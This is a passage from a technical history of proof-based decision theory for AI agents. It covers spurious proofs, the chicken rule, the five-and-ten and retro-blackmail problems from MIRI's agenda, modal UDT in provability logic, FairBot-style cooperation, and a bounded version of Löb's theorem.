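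Realistic agents rarely prove that an action is the best one, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also arises in a more realistic design, in which the agent takes a default action unless it can prove that another is better. If the default is taking the $10, and the agent proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 1, it takes the $5, which makes the second claim vacuously true. The problem therefore comes from comparing actions, which an agent must do if it tries to improve on a default.

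### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already found a remedy in April 2011, in discussions on a decision theory mailing list. He stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, and it is now known as the chicken rule.

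The 2011 post combines the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for all programs. An agent with such a device can find out whether any statement has a proof, by asking whether a program that searches for the proof would stop. There is then no need for a limit on proof length, and the order of the proofs no longer matters. The agent works like this:

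1. If PA proves A() ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a number *u* such that PA proves "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest number.

Slepnev proves in two lemmas that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves from the code of U alone that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

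**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound (proves only truths), it proves no other payoffs for these actions. Suppose it proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof that A() ≠ 1, since U() can't have two values. By the first step, the agent would then return 1, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument works for A() = 2.

So the agent never acts on the chicken rule. It finds exactly the numbers 1,000,000 and 1,000 in the second step and returns 1.

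The rule also blocks step 3 of the five-and-ten derivation, in which the agent takes the $5. Suppose PA proves B, the sentence according to which taking 10 yields 0. PA also proves that taking 10 yields 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't take 10. The rule then makes the agent take 10, so step 3 is false. PA can no longer derive B from the provability of B, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

PA can't prove Lemma 2. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in PA that PA fails to prove some statement would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If PA could prove Lemma 2, it could also prove that the agent returns 1 and therefore does not return 2, and the first step would then make the agent return 2. The agent can reason about each of its options because PA is too weak to prove which one it takes.

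Slepnev thought the main gain was a clear notion of optimality. If PA proves that some action is best, the agent takes it, even though the world is deterministic and contains the agent. The same result holds in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Nesov explains that the agent must not be able to prove "I cooperate", but it only needs to prove "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates", which it can do.

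### What the rule costs

The obvious drawback is the oracle, which no one can build. Nesov's 2012 post describes a version without it. Let *L* be the length of the ordinary proofs that connect each action to its payoff. The agent will have found these by the time it has checked all proofs up to length *L*, so it needs protection from spurious proofs only until then. A spurious proof of length *L* or less could be combined with the ordinary proof for the same action to give a proof, slightly longer than 2*L*, that the agent does not take that action. So the agent first checks all proofs up to about that length, and if it finds a proof that it does not take some action, it takes that action. If the formal system is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so there are no spurious proofs of length *L* or less.

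The programmer therefore has to know *L*, or at least an upper bound on it, so the agent again needs a magic constant. A commenter pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's code. Increasing it might lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would require an even longer check. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in his Newcomb example, where the proofs don't use the agent's code.

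A second problem is that when PA proves no definite payoff for some action, the agent has no basis for comparing it with the others. This often happens in games between agents with different code or different payoffs. In the discussion of the 2011 post, the symmetric prisoner's dilemma was trivial, the case of different algorithms looked moderately hard, and there was "no foothold at all" for different payoffs. One reader suggested treating an action with no provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev accepted that such an agent would run but wasn't willing to call it optimal.

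Some people think the rule avoids the question. An early commenter on the 2011 post first welcomed it as a way to construct counterfactual worlds, then took much of that back. One could get nearly the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyze. But that requires finding every place in the world where the agent occurs, which is the hard part of the problem.

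*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, a later LessWrong post, calls the rule a hack and describes a way around it. Suppose the agent pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose that number. Scans of its brain might let us prove that it pictures a 5 without first proving that it takes the $5. If we then assume that it takes the $10, it would picture a 10 as well, which is a contradiction, so we can prove any payoff for the $10. The rule supposedly isn't triggered, because the agent has proved nothing directly about its choice.

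This objection doesn't work against the agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures a 5, and also proves that it would picture only a 10 if it took the $10, then PA proves that it doesn't take the $10. The oracle reports this and the agent takes the $10, so PA has proved something false. A sound PA therefore could not have proved the fact about the picture. The objection has some force against an agent with a limited search, which might use the fact about the picture without proving the conclusion about its choice.

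The more general complaint in that post is harder to answer. The rule prevents one kind of contradiction, but it doesn't say what a counterfactual is. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* similarly argues that spurious proofs arise because people replace the "if" of counterfactuals with the "if" of logic to reuse existing proof systems, and that the limits of this substitution are unsurprising. A defender of the 2011 agent can reply that the two kinds of "if" agree whenever the formal system can't prove what the agent will do, and that the rule guarantees it can't. That seems right for problems like Newcomb's, where the payoffs follow from the world's code, but it doesn't help with an opponent about whom the system can prove nothing.

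The idea is natural enough to be rediscovered. A LessWrong post from February 2023, *Threatening to do the impossible*, offered it as a solution to spurious counterfactuals, and a reader replied that the chicken rule had done this for proof-based UDT in 2011. The reader added that modal UDT, which restates the agent in provability logic, doesn't need the chicken rule, and that a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length makes the oracle unnecessary too. The author was pleased, having felt that giving the programs an oracle was a bit like cheating.

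## 2014–2015: the problems as MIRI stated them

Most early work on UDT appeared in forum posts, mailing lists and short notes. In December 2014 MIRI turned its open questions into a research agenda with six supporting papers. The agenda is about how to build a smarter-than-human AI system that reliably pursues good goals. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that nobody can justify trusting such a system's decisions without a precise account of what a good decision is. Their section on decision theory states two problems.

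"Theory of Counterfactuals" asks for a theory that yields a procedure which "always identifies the best action available to a given agent in a given environment". The procedure takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action. The theory succeeds if the procedure does this for every agent, including badly designed ones.

"Logical Counterfactuals" supposes that a deterministic program picks an action other than the one it really picks, and asks, "What are the implications of this counterfactual on other algorithms?" It also asks whether anyone can formalize such counterfactuals "in a satisfactory way". Soares and Fallenstein think the general theory probably needs an answer to this. They don't define "satisfactory", so the only firm test of an answer is the one in the first problem.

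In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The retitled version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), states both problems in the same words.

The procedure doesn't have to be one a computer could run. The agenda compares it to chess, where no program searches the whole tree of possible games, but programmers need the idea of that tree to understand what their shortcuts approximate. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game in terms of trees and backtracking, the ideas Poe was missing. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of account for decisions.

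Neither the agenda's section on decision theory nor its supporting paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, names the five-and-ten problem. The closest example is a program that always returns "Low", which causes problems for the proof-based algorithm described below.

### The blackmailer with the original source code

Soares and Fallenstein use a series of blackmail cases to argue that designers cannot rely on a clever enough system to repair its own decision theory.

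A wealthy AI agent trades on the stock market. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict any program from its source code obtains the agent's code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the agent can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay.

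Once the virus is released, a causal agent pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, whereas an agent that would refuse to pay would never face the threat.

As in counterfactual mugging, a causal agent would commit itself in advance, here by rewriting its code to refuse before the researcher obtains it. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a causal agent would also rewrite itself before the copying, because it expects a payoff of 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate and 1 if it leaves its code alone. But if its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own and leaves its code alone. Its preferences are the same at both times, but after the copying it can causally affect less.

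If a causal agent can modify itself at some time *t*, it will afterward do well in Newcomblike problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began earlier. Retro-blackmail exploits this weakness. The researcher now has the agent's *original* source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains that code but before the researcher decides about the virus. The researcher knows this and takes it into account when predicting.

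The agent clearly should commit to refusing to pay. The researcher would predict this from the agent's original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as the behaviour of a separate instance, which its own decision can't influence. Let *d* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The agent expects to lose $100 million × *d* without the commitment and $150 million × *d* with it, so the commitment looks worse whenever *d* is above zero. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

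An earlier opportunity doesn't help, because the agent's original code is already in its causal past by the time it can deliberate.

As in Nesov's puzzle, the agent may itself be the predictor's simulation. If it is, committing to refuse causes the researcher to hold back, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If the agent is real, the commitment costs it at most $50 million. An agent that cares about the real agent's money, and gives itself more than a one-in-three chance of being the simulation, therefore has a causal reason to commit. It loses that reason if the researcher analyses the code without running it.

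Evidential agents are vulnerable to a different blackmailer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a corporate scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and sends a letter explaining the scheme and asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. After receiving the letter, the evidential agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Agents that pay lose about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for agents that refuse.

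CDT gets this last case right, but it fails at retro-blackmail even if it chooses a whole policy in advance. In ordinary blackmail, a CDT agent that chooses a policy this way refuses to pay, because its policy can still affect the researcher. In retro-blackmail it pays, because no policy it adopts now can causally affect a prediction made from its original code. To get both cases right, the agent has to reason as if it sets the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including in the researcher's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to formalize this reasoning.

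### Drawing the graph

One attempt extends Pearl's causal graphs. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the graph has a node for the algorithm A(), with one arrow to the agent's move and another to the copy's move. Setting that node changes both moves. For the imperfect copy that matches the agent 80% of the time, the graph also needs a random node X with an arrow to the copy's move.

Nobody could say how to draw such a graph, but given one, UDT is as easy to state as CDT. It sets the algorithm's node to each policy in turn, carries the change through the graph, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

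*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) divides the difficulty into two parts. First, an accurate model of the world consists of something like molecules, so someone has to find the algorithms inside the physical processes that carry them out, including algorithms that somebody has deliberately obscured. Second, even a perfect method for spotting copies wouldn't produce the graph with X in it, because an opponent that agrees 80% of the time is not a copy.

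The other part is deciding what should change when one algorithm's node changes, which is unclear for any program that correlates with A() without calling it. In physics, an experimenter can often find the direction of a causal arrow by changing one thing and watching the other, but nobody can do this with mathematical facts. If two differently written programs always return the same output, arithmetic doesn't determine whether either should depend on the other.

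Some logical counterfactuals seem to have sensible answers. Soares and Fallenstein mention P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how the cryptography that protects the internet would fail if P were equal to NP. That description would seem just as good after somebody proved that they are different, even though in formal logic anything would then follow from P = NP. A theory of logical graphs would have to explain what makes the description good.

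### Searching from the best outcome down

The other attempt does without the graph. Since the environment is itself an algorithm that contains the agent, one can ask what PA proves about its output. The programmer writes the environment as a program E() that returns an outcome, and the agent as a program A() that returns a policy. The procedure takes both programs, a finite list of outcomes from best to worst, and a finite set of policies:

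1. Start with the best outcome, *o*.
2. For each policy π in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() = π, then E() = *o*". If it does, return π and stop.
3. If no policy passes, move to the next outcome on the list and repeat.
4. If the list runs out, return the policy that comes first in alphabetical order.

The check in step 2 needs a halting oracle, as Slepnev's 2011 agent did. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the procedure to define the best policy, not to be run as a program. The procedure also doesn't require anyone to locate the agent in the environment. If the environment contains three disguised copies of A(), any proof about the outcome has to account for all three.

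Without the chance to self-modify, retro-blackmail has two policies, Pay and Refuse, and three outcomes, $0, −$100 million and −$150 million. The search starts with $0 and tries Pay. An agent that pays gets blackmailed, so there is no proof that paying leads to $0. The search then tries Refuse. The researcher's prediction comes from the same algorithm, so PA can prove that if A() is Refuse, the researcher predicts a refusal and never releases the virus. The outcome is then $0, so the procedure returns Refuse.

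The causal agent compared −100 with −150. Here −150 is not one of the outcomes compared, because an agent gets it only if it is blackmailed and refuses, and neither policy leads to that when the predictor is perfect.

The procedure works only if there is a proof to find. Suppose the researcher makes a random mistake one time in a hundred. Then neither policy guarantees any single outcome, so every check fails and the procedure chooses Pay because it comes before Refuse alphabetically. A programmer could sometimes get around this by having E() return an average, if its code states all the probabilities. That doesn't help when other agents in the environment search for proofs about what this one will do, since PA may then be too weak to settle the outcome.

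Soares and Fallenstein expect that a version for uncertain environments would have to calculate expected utility conditional on A() = π, which would bring back EDT's division by zero.

### Judging itself and judging other programs

The procedure takes the agent as an input, so it can be applied to any program, including one that always returns "Low" although "High" yields 3 and "Med" yields 2. The search starts with the outcome 3. If it tries "Med" before "High", it finds the vacuous proof that "Med" leads to 3 and reports "Med" as the best action available to the program. If it tries "High" first, it gives the right answer by luck.

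One could reply that a program with a fixed output has no options, and so no right answer to miss. Soares and Fallenstein take this seriously enough to ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. But the agenda's test applies to any given agent, so someone who makes this reply needs to explain which programs count as agents. Slepnev gave a similar warning in 2010, saying that his method worked only for an agent's counterfactuals about itself.

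The procedure does much better when the program it examines is the procedure itself. The argument has two steps:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not choose some policy π. Then PA also proves that π leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search stops during its first round.
2. The search can't return π, because PA would then have proved something false. So it returns another policy that provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent really gets that outcome.

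If PA rules out no policy, the proofs the search finds are genuine. Whether or not PA rules out a policy, the agent does as well as it can prove possible.

This also deals with the five-and-ten problem. The procedure first searches for an action that provably yields 10. If it tries the $5 bill first, it finds no proof that taking the $5 yields 10, because such a proof would require a proof that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the agent would then take it. It goes on to the $10 bill, finds the ordinary proof and takes the bill. The troublesome sentence, that taking the $10 yields 0, plays no part because the search for 10 has already succeeded.

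The argument comes from *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), a report that MIRI released in October 2014 and that does name the five-and-ten problem. It concerns agents whose payoff depends only on which action they take, and who know the order in which they look for proofs. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs with a halting oracle and records the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

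For each action, such an agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action, as in Slepnev's second lemma. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the search stops at the first one on the list.

Benson-Tilsen uses this to calculate which action the agent takes, for any number of actions. With a $5 and a $10 bill, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than 5 and also lower than the first payoff it tries for the $5. Three search orders show what can happen:

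| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Payoffs recorded ($5, $10) | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5, 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0, 10 | $10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5, 10 | $10 |

The top row is the five-and-ten problem. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent then records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. In the middle row, the same argument shows that PA proves the agent doesn't take the $5, so the agent makes the right choice, but only because it records a false payoff for the $5.

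In the bottom row, both lists begin with a payoff higher than either bill can give. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take one of the bills, the agent would record 20 for that bill and take it, or take the other bill because it had recorded 20 for that one too. PA would then have proved a falsehood about at least one of the bills. Since PA is sound, this can't happen, and the agent records the true payoffs.

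Starting every list at or above the highest possible payoff has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen's main corollary is that no other search order guarantees the best result for this class of agents. This is easiest to see when payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose the action whose list starts lowest has a starting number below some possible payoff *y*. In a world where another action yields *y*, the agent will never take the action with the lowest start, even if it yields a million times as much.

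So the trick of 2011 is unavoidable for these agents. Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and is unsure whether a UDT agent would delete the rule from its code if it could. The trick is also hard to carry over to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small amount. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

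### Losing to a weaker player

Even an agent that judges its own options correctly can do badly. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The agent can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent and remembers only that UDT is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore reasons that if they write 9, the agent will predict this and write 1, so they write 9. The agent can prove that the human writes 9, so it can prove that writing 1 yields $1 and writing anything higher yields nothing. It writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

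Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that being better at prediction should hurt the agent. Writing 1 is arguably no mistake once the human has written 9, since no one can get more than 1 at that point. But the human wrote 9 only because agents of this kind respond by writing 1. If the agent were known to write 5 whatever happens, the human would do best to write 5 as well.

Choosing a policy before making any observations gives no protection here, because the agent deduces the 9 instead of observing it. To hold firm, it would have to evaluate its policies without relying on that deduction, but the proof-based procedure uses everything PA can prove.

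### If the problem is too hard

Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if no satisfactory formalization exists, or if people can build smarter-than-human systems before finding one. Their fallback is to have the system work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed such indirect approaches.

They don't put much weight on it. The system would have to make that decision before it had the better theory, so its designers would need some reason to trust it, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that current understanding provides one. Even with CDT, someone would still have to specify which part of the world is the agent's action and what counts as an observation.

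They nevertheless described many of the remaining problems as concrete and approachable, and hoped that people would understand decision-making well enough before needing practical solutions. The agenda also cites a recent result that some programs that read each other's source code could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without letting others exploit them.

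## 2014–2016: proof-based agents in provability logic

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents the agenda's result about programs that read each other's source code. Economists and computer scientists had already found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, but a stray comment in one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

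Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, both cooperating and both defecting seem to fit the code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. None gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first, and the typical mistake was to expect each program to wait in vain for the other to commit.

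Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. PA can verify this.
3. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

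The two programs can be written in different languages, because the argument depends only on their behavior. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough arithmetic.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot defects in that case because it cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

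### Reading behaviour off level by level

Barasz and colleagues could work out such matches without running proof searches because they wrote their agents as formulas of provability logic (GL), which is ordinary propositional logic plus the symbol □ for "PA proves". GL has no numbers or quantifiers, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that it captures everything PA can prove in these terms about its own provability. A program can decide whether any given formula is provable in GL, although no program can decide in general whether PA proves a given statement of arithmetic.

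Self-reference could still be an obstacle, because an agent's action depends on proofs about that same action. The equation "p if and only if not p" has no solution, while every sentence solves "p if and only if p". Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* presents a theorem that rules out both problems when p appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side. The equation then has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a program can compute it. For p ↔ □p the solution is "true", by Löb's theorem. For p ↔ ¬□p it is "PA is consistent", or ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

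The restriction to boxes suits these agents. The world may run the agent to get its action, but if the agent also ran the world, the two would loop forever. The agent can therefore only prove things about the world, so the world appears inside a box in the agent's formula.

To find the solution, we can imagine a series of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with every statement either true or false at each level. The logician Krister Segerberg published the mathematics behind this in 1971. The rule for boxes is:

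□X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level.

There is nothing below level 0, so □X is true there for every X, including a contradiction. Level 0 is a situation in which PA is inconsistent, which PA can't rule out. PA proves a statement built only from boxes and logical connectives exactly when the statement is true at every level. The truth value of each such statement stops changing after finitely many levels, and the final value is its actual truth value. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post about matches of this kind, compares the method with filling in a truth table.

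For two FairBots, both boxes are true at level 0, so both programs cooperate there. The boxes are then true at level 1 because both programs cooperate at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects at every level above it. FairBot does in fact defect against this program, but PA can't prove it because FairBot cooperates at level 0. PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent can prove it, since the axiom excludes level 0, which is why PrudentBot needs the stronger system.

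### Modal UDT

Slepnev applied the same logic to single agents, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. (The Alignment Forum gives that date, though Fallenstein was already building on the idea in 2014.) It makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. But Slepnev showed that one arithmetical statement can be so constructed that it is true or false according to what would make another statement true. Let A be the action, O the desired outcome, and define A by

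A ↔ □(A → O)

In words, the agent does A if PA proves that doing A leads to O. O may itself depend on A:

| How O depends on A | Value of A | Value of O |
|---|---|---|
| O is true whatever A is | true | true |
| O is the same as A | true | true |
| O is the opposite of A | false | true |
| O is false whatever A is | false | false |

In the third row the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. A is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on, so the agent doesn't do A, and O is true. O is true wherever that is possible.

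Slepnev extended the construction to any finite number of actions and outcomes, assuming that PA can prove which outcome each action leads to. His post initially claimed that spurious implications would then be unprovable. Fallenstein corrected this in a comment, saying that the agent either finds no spurious implications or gets the best possible outcome anyway. Demski thought the name "logical causality" was too grand because it suggests an account of what would follow from any false mathematical statement, while the construction covers only what would follow from the agent's own actions.

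Modal UDT is an algorithmic version of this construction. It uses the search that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2014, which goes from the best outcome down, but with the agent and the world written in GL. If the search fails, the agent takes a default action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* works through an example in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and checks the $10 bill first. Let T be the statement "the agent takes the $10". The payoff is 10 exactly when T is true. The agent first checks whether PA proves "if T, then the payoff is 10". That statement amounts to "if T, then T", which is true at every level, so the agent takes the $10.

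The calculation is more interesting if the agent checks the $5 bill first.

1. The agent asks whether PA proves "if I take the $5, the payoff is 10". That is "if not T, then T", which is equivalent to T. So this check succeeds exactly when PA proves T, and the agent then takes the $5.
2. If the check fails, the agent asks whether PA proves "if T, the payoff is 10". That check always succeeds, and the agent takes the $10.
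3. Putting these together, T ↔ ¬□T.
4. At level 0, □T is true, so T is false and the agent takes the $5. At level 1, □T is false because T fails at level 0, so the agent takes the $10. It does the same at every higher level.

The agent therefore takes the $10, and PA cannot prove that it will. The equation in step 3 is the one Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem.

### When modal UDT does as well as possible

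In November 2014 Fallenstein proved an optimality theorem for modal UDT on extensional problems, those in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how its code is written. For every problem that GL can prove is extensional, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ.

In the proof, φ is a statement of which outcome each action actually leads to, and *j* is the best of these outcomes.

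1. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that some action leads to *j*, so its search stops at *j* or earlier.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, having proved that some action leads to a better outcome. The agent takes that action. Since PA and φ are true, it then really gets the better outcome, which contradicts the choice of *j*.

This may look like cheating, because φ contains the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version, suggested by Paul Christiano, that is harder to dismiss. On an extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that can be written in GL, provided that modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what payoff the rival gets.

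Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that no tailor-made axiom is needed. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Adding these axioms discards the lowest levels, so PA+*n* proves whatever is true from level *n* upwards. Every relevant statement has a fixed truth value from some level upwards, so PA+*n* can prove all the relevant facts once *n* is large enough. The agent needs only enough of these consistency axioms, and how many depends on the problem.

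### Problems built to defeat a given agent

The dependence on the problem is unavoidable. LessWrong member drnickbone had argued that for any decision theory there is a fair-looking problem on which it fails and a simple alternative succeeds, and Fallenstein turned this into a theorem about GL. The "evil" problem for a theory gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does what the theory would do when facing that same problem, and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a problem exists. The problem is extensional because agents that act alike get the same outcome.

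Suppose the actions are "left" and "right" and the payoffs are 5 and 10. The problem pays 10 for doing the opposite of modal UDT with PA. That agent itself always gets 5. It checks "left" before "right", and its search comes to this:

- If PA proves that it doesn't go left, it goes left, because "left leads to 10" is then vacuously provable.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that it goes left, it goes right, for the same kind of reason.
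- Otherwise it settles for 5 and goes left.

The agent goes left at level 0, right at level 1, and left from level 2 on. So it really goes left and gets 5, while a program that always goes right gets 10. Modal UDT with PA+2 can prove what the weaker agent does, so it also goes right and gets 10. But the versions with PA+2 and PA+3 each have an evil problem of their own.

One commenter did not consider this a serious flaw, because the problem contains a computational question slightly too hard for the losing agent, which would do as well as its rival if told the answer. Fallenstein's optimality theorem supports this view, since an extra true axiom serves as that kind of hint. The losing agent's failure still means that no single agent of this kind is best on all extensional problems, whereas MIRI's agenda had asked for one procedure that always identifies the best action.

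### Worlds that predict by proof

Proof-based agents do worse when the world searches for proofs about the agent instead of running it. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two such worlds, each with actions *a* and *b*. In World 1 the good outcome occurs if PA proves that the agent does *a*, and in World 2 it occurs if PA proves that the agent does *b*. At level 0 every box is true, so an agent written in GL does the same thing there in both worlds. If it does *a* at level 0, PA can't prove that it does *b*, and it fails in World 2. If it does *b*, it fails in World 1. The agent therefore fails in at least one of the worlds, even with stronger axioms, although a program that always does *a* succeeds in World 1 and one that always does *b* succeeds in World 2.

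Newcomb's problem can take this form too. Suppose Omega puts the million in the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. Fallenstein and Soares first worked out on a whiteboard what modal UDT does here. In February 2015 they wrote a program that computes modal UDT's choices, and it gave a different answer. They went back and found a mistake in their proof. The program's answer was that the agent takes whatever its default action happens to be. If the agent checks one-boxing before two-boxing at each payoff, the levels run as follows:

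| Level | Agent takes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full |
| 1 | both | full |
| 2 | both | empty |
| 3 | one box | empty |
| 4 and above | the default | empty |

From level 4 on, every check fails. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one, whereas a program that simply takes one box gets the million. Two-boxing at levels 1 and 2 is enough to stop PA from proving that the agent takes one box. LaVictoire disliked the name "modal UDT" because the agent fails on the sort of problem that motivated updateless decision theory.

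Another difficulty is that, in games between programs, no agent can be best against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently against at least one modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperate with an unconditional defector. Barasz and colleagues think, however, that a TrollBot would rarely turn up unless someone had built it on purpose.

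### Why the chicken rule keeps coming back

Even if no agent is best everywhere, some may be best in easy worlds. In November 2014, Benson-Tilsen identified which agents are best in "transparent" worlds, where PA proves a payoff for every action. The agent learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given payoff, and it must reach a decision whatever the oracle answers.

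Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives a way to compute what any such agent does. First suppose that PA rules out every action, so that the oracle answers yes to every question, and see which action the agent would take. Then give the agent the true payoff of that action only, and see what it takes now. Continue until the agent picks an action it has picked before, which is the action it really takes.

Suppose an agent picks the $5 at the first step, learns that the $5 pays 5, and picks it again while the $10 still appears to be ruled out. The calculation then stops, and the agent takes the $5. It never considered the other bill's payoff, so it would also leave behind a bill worth a million. To avoid this, an agent has to pick each action in turn while that action still looks impossible, and only then compare payoffs. Picking an action because PA has ruled it out is called the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen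 concludes that any agent that gets the best payoff in all simple worlds must follow this rule. Only the order in which it checks the actions can vary.

This supersedes Benson-Tilsen's report from the month before, which covered only agents that search through lists of payoffs. The theorem still assumes that payoffs have no upper limit, and it leaves open whether some optimal agent would run forever on oracle answers that never actually occur. The assumption of transparency excludes most games between agents of this kind. If another player also has an oracle, PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent and that the other player's oracle answers yes to everything, so PA may be unable to prove any payoff.

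### Doing without the oracle

The agents described so far need a halting oracle or unlimited time because they act on whether a proof of any length exists. Barasz and colleagues expected similar results for agents with limited computation. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a more complicated version of the optimality result for UDT with bounded proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which is a general tool for such results.

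Let FairBot_k be a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply when two such programs play each other, because the proof of cooperation it guarantees might be longer than *k* characters, in which case both would defect.

Critch gets around this with a single proof that covers every *k*. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* adds roughly as many characters as it takes to write *k* down. If *k* is 10^100, writing it down takes 333 binary digits, a tiny fraction of the limit.

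In the theorem, p(k) is a statement about a number *k*, and f is a computable function that limits the proof length for each *k*. Suppose PA proves, as a single statement, that for every *k*, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every *k* above some threshold.

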